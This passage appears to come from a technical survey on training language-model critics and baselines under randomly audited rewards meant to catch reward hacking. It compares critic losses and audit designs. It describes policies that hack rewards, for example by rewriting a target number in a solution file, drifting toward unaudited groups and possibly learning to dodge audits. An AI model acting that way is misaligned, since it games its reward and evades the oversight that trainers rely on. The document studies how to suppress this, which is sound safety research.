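Audited rewards in the running example range from −49 to 1, but the critic estimates their average, which lies between 0 and 1. Its output should therefore be limited to the range of the true reward, 0 to 1. (If the trainer wants hacks to score below honest failures, at −1 for example, the lower bound should be −1.) A lower bound of −49 would still allow the prediction of −4 that caused trouble earlier. At the start of a response, the worst prediction between 0 and 1 is 0, which raises the mean squared difference between reward and baseline from 4.99 to 5.80. A prediction of −4 raises it to 29.0.

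The bound doesn't change how hard a spike pulls on the critic. For a range of 0 to 1, the gradient of the squared error with respect to z is

2(V − target) × sin²(πV)/π

The second factor, the slope of the arctangent, is nearly zero at both ends of the range. At any given V it scales the pull of every target equally, so the pulls still balance at 0.9. But one spike can push z so low that the slope is almost zero, and then ordinary targets hardly move the prediction back up.

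The table shows this for a critic that makes a single prediction, which starts at 0.9, and is trained on one spike followed by targets of 1. The step sizes are set so that, when the prediction is 0.9, an update on an ordinary target closes 1% of the gap between them.

| Output and loss | Prediction after the spike | Responses spent below 0.1 | Responses to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | 0.40 | 0 | 178 |
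| Arctangent, squared error | 0.02 | about 240 | about 270 |
| Logistic, cross-entropy | 0.03 | 11 | 131 |

So at this step size the bounded critic does worse than the linear one. With steps a tenth as large, the spike lowers the bounded critic's output only to 0.81 and the linear critic's to 0.85. The trap matters mainly with high learning rates or several passes over the same spike.

The last row uses the standard output for yes-or-no predictions, V = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with the loss

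−target × log V − (1 − target) × log(1 − V)

The loss has gradient V − target with respect to z, so the gradient from ordinary targets doesn't vanish when V is near 0. The loss is also linear in the target, so its average depends only on the average target. Its minimum is still at V = 0.9 when one target in 500 is −49, although the loss on a single response can then be negative. Venkatraman and colleagues used this loss with ordinary 0/1 rewards and found it slightly better than squared error in early experiments.

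Clipping the −49 to 0 to fit the range would raise the average target to 0.998, and the audits would then have almost no effect on what the critic learns. A bounded output is better suited to the unscaled verdicts of audited responses, which are already between 0 and 1.

Normalising advantages across each batch is a worse idea with audits than without them. With a constant baseline and 512 one-token responses, a single spike has a normalised advantage of −22.6, but two spikes get −16.0 each. A hack's penalty therefore depends on how many others the judge caught in the same batch. In the 36% of batches without a spike, every reward is 1, so the advantages differ only because the critic's predictions do. Normalisation scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1, however small and meaningless they are.

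### Predicting a distribution over bins

Alternatively, the critic can output a probability for each of many bins covering the range of possible values. Its prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. The trainer converts each target into a distribution over the bins and uses cross-entropy to measure how far the critic's distribution is from it. Imani and White (2018) proposed a family of losses of this type in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*.

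There are several ways to convert a target y. A one-hot target puts all the probability in the bin that contains y. A two-hot target splits it between the two nearest bin centres, giving the upper one

(y − lower centre) / (upper centre − lower centre)

and the lower one the rest, so that the mean is exactly y. A smoothed target, known as HL-Gauss, spreads the probability over nearby bins according to a bell curve centred on y.

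With enough data and a flexible network, the critic learns the average of the target distributions, so its prediction is right on average if each target distribution has the right mean. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) proves that smoothing the targets causes an error of at most half a bin width if the bell curve fits within the range. Suppose the range is exactly −49 to 1, with 101 bins and a bell curve whose standard deviation is three quarters of a bin. A target of 1 then loses half of its curve, and the remaining half has a mean of 0.66. The critic's prediction would settle at 0.56 instead of 0.9.

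Padding the range fixes that, but a range of −49 to 1 is still wasteful because only about two of the 101 bins lie between 0 and 1. Covering the whole range as finely as a typical critic for 0/1 rewards would take about 4,200 bins, nearly all of which would never contain a target. A new critic that spreads its probability evenly would start by predicting −24. To distinguish a value of 0.98 from one of 0.82, the critic also has to distinguish a spike probability of 0.04% from one of 0.36%, and any error in that probability is multiplied by fifty in the prediction.

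Imani and White argue that these losses are easier to optimise because their gradients are bounded. In their bound, the error term is at most 2 for cross-entropy, while for squared error it is the size of the error, which is 49.9 for a spike. Bounded gradients don't reduce a spike's influence relative to ordinary targets, though. At the correct prediction, the gradients from all targets must cancel, so under any loss that preserves the mean, one spike's gradient must be as large as those of 499 ordinary responses combined.

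### Evidence for classification losses

Good evidence supports these losses where rewards are ordinary. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared them with squared error on Atari games, robotic manipulation and the word game Wordle. Smoothed targets generally did best, with a peak success rate 67% higher than squared error in the robotics tasks. Two-hot targets did worse than squared error when agents learned Atari games by playing them. Training the weighted average of the bins with squared error brought no gain, so the benefit comes from the cross-entropy loss.

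Farebrother and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards, and performance fell more slowly with smoothed targets than with squared error. Imani and colleagues replaced some training targets with random numbers. Smoothed targets again held up better than squared error, but absolute error held up best. Absolute error ignores audits completely, so doing well on that test is not a reason to choose a loss here. In both tests the loss should ignore the noise, whereas a reward spike from an audit carries nearly all the information.

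*Start Classifying* (2026) changed only the critic's output and loss when training a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO. It used 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1. The margins below 0 and above 1 keep the bell curves from being cut off. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Critic | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9 |
| Two outcomes, cross-entropy | 15.5 |
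| One-hot | 14.9 |
| Two-hot | 17.6 |
| Smoothed | 18.7 |
| No critic (DAPO) | 16.0 |

The smoothed critic was also better calibrated, with a squared error 19% lower than the ordinary critic's when measured against 256 continuations from each partial solution. The ordinary critic overvalued solutions that were likely to fail, so late in training the average failure got an advantage of −0.60 and the average success only +0.23. With the smoothed critic, the two advantages were about equal in size.

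Some of the differences in the table are hard to explain by the loss. With rewards of 0 and 1 and these bins, the means of the one-hot and two-hot targets differ by only 0.001, yet the resulting policies are 2.7 points apart. Softer targets may help optimisation, as *Start Classifying* suggests, but part of the gap could be chance variation between runs. But the smoothed critic also beat squared error by 1.9 points on a second model, which has 4 billion parameters.

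### Rescaling the targets

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues tested on the binary-number task described earlier, keeps the linear output and squared error but normalises the targets. It tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Changing μ and σ would normally change every prediction at once, so PopArt adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b to compensate:

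new w = (σ / new σ) × w
new b = (σb + μ − new μ) / new σ

The predictions stay exactly as they were, and only then does the network learn from the new target.

In the running example σ is about 2.2, so normalisation turns an ordinary target into 0.04 and a spike into −22. This shrinks everything else along with the spike. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that no normalised target can exceed √((1−β)/β) in magnitude, where β is the step size of the running averages. This limit is below 22 only if β is above 0.002, which means averaging over fewer than 500 responses, the typical gap between spikes.

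Such short averages bias the critic. At β = 0.01, the first spike raises the variance estimate to about 25, which falls to 0.16 after 500 ordinary responses. PopArt in effect divides the updates to all layers below the last by this variance. An ordinary target just before the next spike therefore gets about 150 times as much weight, relative to its error, as the first spike did, and those layers learn mostly from targets of 1. A much smaller β avoids the problem, but then PopArt does little more than divide by a constant, which the trainer could choose in advance from the known audit rate and reward range.

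Recent evidence for PopArt comes from a setting where all rewards are large. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, PopArt enabled the agent to learn when every reward was 1,000 times larger, but slightly lowered the score at the normal scale, from 0.993 to 0.975. When rewards were 1,000 times smaller, the agent failed with or without it. For language models, *EasyPPO* instead normalises the critic's regression for noise, and reports steadier training with both critic batch configurations it tried.

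### Critics that see more than the policy

The critic is used only during training, so its inputs can include information that the policy doesn't get. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. As noted earlier, extra inputs add no bias at λ = 1 if they are independent of the current token given the text so far. Reference answers, grading rubrics and other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but feedback on the response itself does not.

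A reference answer makes the value easier for the critic to compute. It doesn't change the correct value, because the prompt already determines the answer. For example, a privileged critic can judge a half-finished Sudoku by comparing the grid with the solution, while an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The critic received the solution on Sudoku and on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. On CodeIO, the task of predicting programs' inputs and outputs, it received three other responses and their rewards. The privileged critic led to the highest reward in every setting, including CodeIO, where the ordinary critic had done worse than the group average. The gain was largest on Sudoku. Each critic run used 16 more GPUs than the corresponding run without a critic, so only the comparison between the two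 critics used the same number of GPUs.

In a side experiment on the reasoning puzzles, λ = 0.99989 gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 for both kinds of critic. With λ = 0.99989, the first token of an 8,192-token response still gets about 40% of the final reward.

Qi and colleagues had more mixed results. Giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning on the 1,460 problems, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then fell. On the 40,300 problems, the reference answer helped throughout. In a task graded by rubric, giving the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

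With audited rewards, privileged information can't reduce the audit noise, and even a perfect critic lowers the variance of 4.99 by at most 0.09. Privileged information could matter more when λ is below 1, because a critic that values a hack at 0.9 can then reverse the update. The most useful input would be information that helps the critic recognise a hack, such as the judge's instructions or hidden tests.

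### Past audit findings as an input

The critic could also receive the judge's findings on earlier responses to the same prompt, but none of these experiments tested this. The CodeIO critic comes closest, since it received other responses and their rewards, but those rewards were complete and the responses came from the current policy.

Audit findings from earlier batches meet the condition for staying unbiased, because the policy samples its next token without reference to them. Findings on other responses in the same batch also meet it if the trainer draws each audit independently. They don't meet it if the trainer uses a fixed audit budget on the most suspicious responses, because whether another response is audited then depends on how suspicious the current one looks, and so on its tokens.

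Giving the critic only a count of a prompt's past audit verdicts would add little. In the two-class example, one confirmed hack lowers the correct prediction for a prompt from 0.90 to 0.84, and one confirmed honest response raises it to 0.91. With eight responses per prompt and a 2% audit rate, a prompt gets about one audit every six passes. Even knowing the prompt's class for certain would remove only 0.0064 of the variance.

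A description of how a hack worked could help the critic more. If the critic reads that an earlier response rewrote the target number in its own solution file, it might recognise the same trick at once, whereas learning it from rewards alone could take hundreds of hacks. Findings on other prompts would be just as admissible and more plentiful. But the critic would have to learn how to use the findings, with only the same few audits to learn from. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that too much extra context can make a critic worse, and old findings may describe tricks that the policy no longer uses. The trainer could check for both problems by comparing a critic that sees the findings with one that doesn't, on audited responses that neither has trained on.

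## Replacing the critic with sampled baselines

Even with better targets, bounded outputs and extra inputs, the critic is a second network that must learn from a few audits. Critic-free methods remove that network, so a reward spike can distort the baseline only in the batch where it occurs.

### Batch mean, leave-one-out and centred rewards

The simplest version, REINFORCE with a batch mean, subtracts the average reward of all responses in the batch from each response's reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples G responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average of the other G − 1. GRPO with centred rewards, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced as Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response's own reward. In all three methods, every token in a response gets the same weight.

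Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for such simple methods in language models. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expected noisy gradients to do less harm than in a network that starts from random weights. In their experiments, basic policy-gradient training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, and RLOO also beat PPO consistently. When they lowered PPO's λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell each time. But a learned reward model scored every response in those runs, so there was no audit noise.

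### Why leaving one out adds no bias

Let Rᵢ be the reward of response i, ψᵢ its score ∇log π(yᵢ | x), and bᵢ the average reward of the other responses in its group. The trainer samples and audits the responses independently, so the baseline lemma applies:

E[ bᵢ ψᵢ ] = E[bᵢ] × E[ψᵢ] = E[bᵢ] × 0 = 0.

The average of the whole group, R̄, includes Rᵢ and so isn't independent of the response. But it equals (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, which gives

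Rᵢ − R̄ = ((G − 1)/G) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

This holds for every response in every sample, not only on average, so including a response's own reward shrinks all the weights by the same factor. The same algebra works for a batch mean, where the factor is 511/512 for a batch of 512. *ViRA* (2026) notes that standard GRPO adds bias when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because that divisor depends on the response's own reward.

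Clipping can add bias even on the first pass over the data, because many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that clipping the probability ratio token by token leaves an extra term in the expected update, even with a group-mean baseline. The trainer can remove this term by computing the average clipped score over the whole vocabulary at each position and subtracting it from the clipped score of the token there.

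### One spike in a group of eight

When a group of eight responses contains one caught hack, leave-one-out gives that hack a weight of −50 and each of the other seven responses +7.14, as calculated earlier. In about half of such groups, at least one of those seven is an uncaught hack, and the update reinforces it as much as it does the honest responses.

That apparently serious flaw disappears on average. We can see this by considering every possible audit result for a group with six honest responses and two hacks, A and B.

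| Hacks caught | Probability | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of each honest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9604 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.0196 | −50 | +7.14 | +7.14 |
| Only B | 0.0196 | +7.14 | −50 | +7.14 |
| Both | 0.0004 | −42.86 | −42.86 | +14.29 |
| Average | | −0.857 | −0.857 | +0.286 |

A full audit would give each hack a weight of 0 − 6/7 and each honest response a weight of 1 − 5/7, the same as in the last row.

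Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give another way to see what the update does. They prove that the leave-one-out gradient is the average, over all pairs of responses in the group, of

½ (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

A group of eight responses has 28 pairs. When exactly one response is a caught hack, only the seven pairs that include it contribute. An undetected hack and an honest response have the same reward, so comparing them contributes nothing.

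Groups without a spike contribute nothing to the update. Typically only one of the 64 groups in a batch has any effect, and in 36% of batches the whole update is zero. With a batch mean, a single spike gives each of the other 511 responses a weight of +0.098. The total upward push is 50 with either baseline, but the batch mean spreads it over 511 responses and the group mean over seven.

### Do critic-free methods have higher variance?

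de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, name higher gradient variance as a risk of removing the critic, and the claim is common. Under audit noise it is mostly wrong, at least when the critic serves only as a baseline.

If a prompt's rewards have variance σ², the average of seven other responses has variance σ²/7. It is independent of the response's own reward, so the variances add:

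Var(Rᵢ − bᵢ) = σ² + σ²/7 = (8/7) σ²

That is only 1/7 more than with a perfect baseline for the prompt. The next table adds leave-one-out means to the earlier comparison of baselines for the two classes of prompt. As before, it gives the mean squared difference between reward and baseline.

| Baseline | Full audit | 2% audit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect critic, after any hack is visible | 0 | 4.90 |
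| Perfect value for each prompt | 0.084 | 4.98 |
| Leave-one-out mean of a batch of 512 | 0.090 | 5.00 |
| Leave-one-out mean of a group of eight | 0.096 | 5.70 |
| None | 0.90 | 5.80 |

At a 2% audit rate, even a perfect critic beats the batch mean by only 2% late in the response, and the overreacting critic described earlier scored 8.99, much worse than either sampled mean.

The group mean is barely better than no baseline here, because its noise nearly cancels its benefit. Venkatraman and colleagues note that, for 0/1 rewards and a success rate of one half, doubling the group from 8 to 16 lowers the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13. For audited rewards in the running example, the standard error is 0.84 with a group of eight. A group would need about 780 responses for its mean to be a better baseline than a constant 0.9. It would need more than 55 even if the model always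 hacked some prompts and never hacked the others. When audits are rare, averaging over the batch is therefore probably better than averaging over the group.

The extra 1/7 can itself be an overestimate. By Han and Hu's exact formula, the leave-one-out gradient has an excess variance of

( ‖g‖² + Var(R) × E‖ψ‖² ) / ( G(G − 1) )

over one with the true mean as its baseline, where g is the true gradient. In the one-token version of the running example, this is only 1.6% of the total. Spikes occur only on the rare cheating token, which has a long score, while the baseline's noise multiplies scores of all lengths.

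Critic-free methods lose credit assignment within a response and the variance reduction from bootstrapping. At λ = 1, losing credit assignment hardly matters under rare audits, since every token in a caught hack gets an advantage of about −50 even with a perfect critic. Losing bootstrapping matters more, because bootstrapping from a correct critic can remove most of the audit noise, which no average of final rewards can do.

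The experiments by de Oliveira and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained small networks on five classic control tasks, with ten random seeds each. PPO clearly beat every critic-free variant on four tasks, but the critic-free variants performed about the same as one another, even when the baseline was a random number or absent. So the choice of baseline mattered little, and PPO's advantage probably came from something else. PPO also had a discount factor of 0.99 and bootstrapped after 128 steps, while the others used whole episodes without discounting. In a separate test of PPO, bootstrapping was essential on HalfCheetah, the simulated robot on which every undiscounted critic-free variant failed.

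The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task, where critic-free methods often did better. PPO reached the maximum score there and then deteriorated, perhaps because nobody had tuned it for the task. Groups of eight also beat larger groups, but the groups mixed episodes with different starting states, so the result is weak evidence about groups of responses to one prompt.

### Alignment, noise scale and the crossover

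*To Critic Or Not To Critic* is the most thorough comparison of the two approaches. Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and jointly varied batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and task difficulty. Earlier studies had usually compared the methods at a single batch size.

Their analysis concerns the direction of the gradient, because optimizers such as Adam make the size of an update largely independent of the gradient's length. They describe each method by its alignment c and its noise scale ν. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient g, so it is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The noise scale, introduced earlier, is the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large.

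For a batch of B responses, the expected squared length of the gradient is the squared length of its average times (1 + ν/B). Its component along g is on average c times the length of the average gradient. Dividing this component by the typical length gives the cosine model:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

In a small batch, noise dominates and the cosine is about c√(B/ν). As the batch grows, the cosine approaches its upper limit, c. Dr. GRPO has c = 1 because its average gradient is g times (G − 1)/G. PPO with bootstrapping usually has less noise, but its critic's errors reduce c.

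GRPO therefore has the higher expected cosine when

c_G² / (1 + ν_G/B) > c_P² / (1 + ν_P/B),

where G stands for GRPO and P for PPO. Multiplying out and solving for B gives the crossover batch size:

B\* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

PPO is better below B\* and GRPO above it. If B\* is negative, GRPO is better at every batch size.

Wei and colleagues tested the model in two control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. They measured c and ν at a batch size of 65,536 and predicted the cosine at smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO. It had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons and was worse on both measures in the other 24.

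GRPO's noise scale rose with episode length, from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions. This is expected in theory because the scores of successive actions are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up, while the episode still earns only one reward.

### Results for control, mathematics and terminal agents

In the control tasks, the agent received its reward only at the end of each episode, as language models usually do. The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter model carried out tasks by typing commands, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. PPO's critic used λ = 1 for its targets, while the policy used a length-adaptive λ, where a larger α means less bootstrapping.

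The table gives the batch size from which GRPO led. Where GRPO and PPO were tied at the largest size tested, it gives the batch size from which PPO no longer led. A lead means a difference of more than two standard errors.

| Setting | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
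| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

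GRPO mostly caught up with heavily bootstrapped PPO but often only tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO. The model predicts this, since lighter bootstrapping reduces alignment less. The gaps in the language-model runs were modest, as the average test scores (in percent) show.

| Setting and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
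| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

A critic also takes computing time, so Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU-hours for each run. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 in about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 against 342). The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run would bring the total to about 141 hours, still well below GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

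The evidence is weaker for language models than for control. Each terminal result comes from one training run, and each language-model setting used one starting model. GRPO in those settings divided by the group's standard deviation, so its alignment may not have been 1. The critics were also pretrained and given reference solutions or hidden tests, although a critic without the reference solutions gave similar accuracy in mathematics.

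### If audits multiply the noise scale

Wei and colleagues did not test audited rewards, but in their formula, multiplying both noise scales by the same factor multiplies B\* by that factor. If the model holds, the 70-fold increase found earlier for 2% audits would move a crossover from 1,024 responses to about 72,000, making a critic look far more attractive.

This assumes the critic stays as accurate as before, which is unlikely when audits are rare. The next table starts from invented but plausible values, with c_G = 1 throughout.

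| Case | c_P | ν_P | ν_G | Crossover batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 0.8 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,170 |
| Both noise scales 70 times larger | 0.8 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 152,000 |
| Bootstrapping removes more of PPO's noise | 0.8 | 10,000 | 140,000 | 221,000 |
| Critic less accurate | 0.6 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 24,000 |
| Critic much less accurate | 0.4 | 35,000 | 140,000 | None: GRPO always better |

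With these noise scales, PPO has no advantage at any batch size once its alignment falls below 0.5. In the earlier example where bootstrapping reversed the update against hacking, PPO's alignment would be negative. So audits make a good critic both more valuable and harder to get, and we can't tell from the model alone which effect is stronger.

The cosine model is also less reliable for spikes. It is accurate when the gradient's length varies little between batches, but GRPO's gradient is exactly zero in batches without a spike and very large in others. The model is more reliable for batches of many thousands, which contain dozens of spikes.

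### One response per prompt, with a critic

With a group baseline, the trainer must wait for the slowest response in each group, a delay that none of these formulas include. This matters for agents, whose attempts vary greatly in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SAO, that samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished. SAO has no group to average, so it relies on a critic.

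Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on much more data than usual, update it twice for each policy update, and freeze its attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. They also exclude tokens whose probability has changed too much since generation. They tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems using Python. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems.

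| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with the same token exclusion | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |

SAO scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and GRPO scored 27.0%. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its training.

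Hou and colleagues take the last row of the table as evidence that a well-trained critic is necessary. But GRPO has no critic either, and it scored 14 to 16 points higher than the running average. Stale rewards are a likelier explanation for the running average's lower score, because with one response per pass, a prompt's last eight rewards come from much older versions of the policy. They didn't report results for a plain batch mean on these problems. It is the obvious alternative for single responses, and with rare audits it is close to the best possible baseline at λ = 1.

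With audited rewards, SAO's two critic updates per batch would also make the critic overreact more to each spike.

*Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, reproduced that method without its large-scale pretraining and traced the slow start to the untrained critic. Once the critic had learned to track the rewards, it helped assign credit in long interactions with tools but added little in single-turn reasoning. *Li²SAO*'s own method begins with group comparisons and makes a one-time switch to single responses when the critic seems well enough calibrated. With audited rewards, the trainer would have to check that calibration against the judge's verdicts.

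## Training runs that used audited rewards

Three papers from September and October 2026 report training language models on rewards that included random audits. None of them used a critic. Li and colleagues used GRPO, Moya and colleagues used group baselines, and Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used RLOO. Their results show how audit noise affects a policy, but give only indirect evidence about how it would affect a value estimate.

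### Audit probability times correction

Li and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model for LeetCode programming problems and a 3-billion-parameter model for Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task. Unaudited training had already taught both models to cheat, and about a quarter of their responses were hacks. The researchers then trained from these checkpoints for 40 steps with each audit design.

In Countdown-Code, a pass (a response that the proxy accepted) earned 1.2 and a well-formed failure earned 0.2. Only passes could be hacks, so the trainer audited only passes, with a usual budget of 28% of them. The intended reward for a hack was −0.8, as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass was above it.

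Suppose the trainer audits a hack with probability π and, on catching it, replaces the 1.2 with a reward c. The hack's average reward is

1.2 + π(c − 1.2)

Subtracting the group mean and adding up the responses' scores are both linear, so the expected update depends on the audit design only through π(c − 1.2) for each hack. Whether whole groups are audited together or each response is audited independently affects the noise in the update but not its average.

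| Design | Audit probability | Reward of a caught hack | Average reward of a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | – | 1.2 |
| Full audit | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Random audits, scaled up | 0.28 | −5.94 | −0.8 |
| Random audits, not scaled up | 0.28 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

Without scaling, a hack still gets more reward on average than an honest failure, so the model does better by cheating whenever it can't solve the problem. In the one Countdown-Code run that audited random groups without scaling, hacks made up 50% of responses in the last ten steps.

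This lemma holds only for centred advantages. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, a single spike among eight responses gets an advantage of about −2.47 however large it is, and the other seven get about +0.35 each. In the running example, a reward of −49 would then have no more effect than a reward of 0, so scaling by 1/p would change nothing. Li and colleagues tested the division in one Countdown-Code run with scaled random audits. The final hack rate was 19%, compared with 0.8% without the division.

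### Which responses to audit

Li and colleagues' own design audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out, and doesn't scale anything up. It uses this order because an undetected hack gains most when few other responses in its group pass. With 16 responses per group and normalised advantages, a passing response has an advantage of +2.56 if two responses pass, but only +0.56 if twelve do. They prove that, for a fixed policy and a fixed penalty, this order is the best way to choose whole groups by pass count, as long as the value of an audit doesn't rise with the number of passes in the group.

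The size of the penalty matters as much as the order. In LeetCode, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5. Before auditing, each hack in a group of four hacks and twelve failures scores 2.25 above the group mean. If caught hacks get 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. If they get −2.5, each hack scores 2.25 below the mean, so the update discourages hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them without the audit. In single runs that audited the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at every step, the final hack rate was 46% with the milder penalty and 0.04% with the harsher one.

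With the harsher penalty and an audit budget of a third of the passes, the low-pass design brought LeetCode hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. Auditing groups in random order used almost twice as many audits and still left 36% to 52% hacks, hardly better than the 53% without audits. But with a budget of 10% of the passes, the low-pass design also failed, leaving 40% and 45% hacks in two seeds.

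Under this design, groups with many passes are never audited, so no reweighting can recover the true average reward. On problems where most responses pass, a critic trained on these rewards would learn to value a hack as highly as a correct answer. The policy can also drift towards the unaudited groups. In the LeetCode runs with the milder penalty, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%.

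*Rent-Seeking Language Models* found less benefit from targeting. Its targeted design audited a response whenever one learned reward model scored it much higher than another did. Per thousand audits, this improved the final policy about as much as random auditing did. Training also widened the gap between the two models' scores, which pushed the audit rate from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more responses than expected had gaps just below the audit threshold, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random auditing was not statistically clear.

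The two results are compatible. In Li and colleagues' runs, random audits with a fixed penalty were too weak to make cheating unprofitable, so the outcome depended on which groups were audited. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, random audits carried fines large enough to cancel the excess reward on average, so targeting the audits could help less.

### Two unbiased corrections and a biased one

The experiment that bears most directly on audit noise compared the low-pass design with two unbiased corrections in Countdown-Code. One was the audited reward itself, with random audits of single responses and caught hacks at −5.94. The other came from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, which Li and colleagues describe and tested. It applies the same idea to advantages instead of rewards. The trainer audits a whole group with probability q and sets Z to 1 if the audit happens. Response i then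 gets

Aᵢ(proxy) + (Z/q) × ( Aᵢ(full audit) − Aᵢ(proxy) )

where the two A terms are its advantages under the proxy rewards and under fully audited rewards. The average over audit draws is Aᵢ(full audit). This remains true with standard-deviation normalisation, because the trainer normalises before scaling up.

In the running example with q = 0.02, each hack in an audited group with two hacks would get a weight of −37.5, and each honest response would get +12.5. Auditing whole groups never reinforces an undetected hack when another hack in its group is caught, as auditing single responses can. But it concentrates the audits in fewer groups, so 48% of batches would produce no update, compared with 36% for single-response audits.

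Li and colleagues tested the final models on 1,000 new problems. The table gives audit counts and hack rates for the first seed, and the low-pass design's lead in accuracy for each seed.

| Design | Audits | Hacks in last ten steps (%) | Low-pass lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass groups first | 1,403 | 0.08 | – |
| Audited reward, single responses | 1,341 | 0.82 | 6.1, 11.8, 7.3 |
| Group-level correction | 1,429 | 2.19 | 8.0, 11.5, 10.0 |
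| Group-level correction, more audits in low-pass groups | 1,498 | 0.27 | 1.2 (one seed) |
| Full audit | 5,089 | 0.12 | −2.1, 0.0, 2.2 |

Both unbiased corrections nearly eliminated hacking, but the resulting models solved fewer problems. In the second seed, for example, the low-pass model solved about 52% of the new problems, and the model trained on the audited reward solved about 41%.

The full audit shows that the expected update was not at fault. On any given batch, the group-level correction has the same average gradient as a full audit. If that average were a poor direction for training, the full audit would have done badly as well, but it stayed within about two points of the low-pass design. What differs is how widely individual updates scatter around the average. Reducing the scatter helped: auditing low-pass groups more often, with the scaling adjusted to match, kept the average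 the same and recovered most of the lost accuracy. (Choosing those audit rates took 5,250 extra labels, which the table's count leaves out.)

The comparison with the single-response audited reward is less controlled, because only the low-pass runs used standard-deviation normalisation. This difference can't explain the gap, because the low-pass design did even better without normalisation, beating the audited reward by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds tested.

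Li and colleagues don't identify which part of the randomness causes the damage. The optimizer may turn noise into bias. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and capped the length of the gradient. Neither operation is linear, so two designs with the same average gradient can produce different average steps. All the designs also shared one learning rate, and a smaller one might have suited the noisier designs better.

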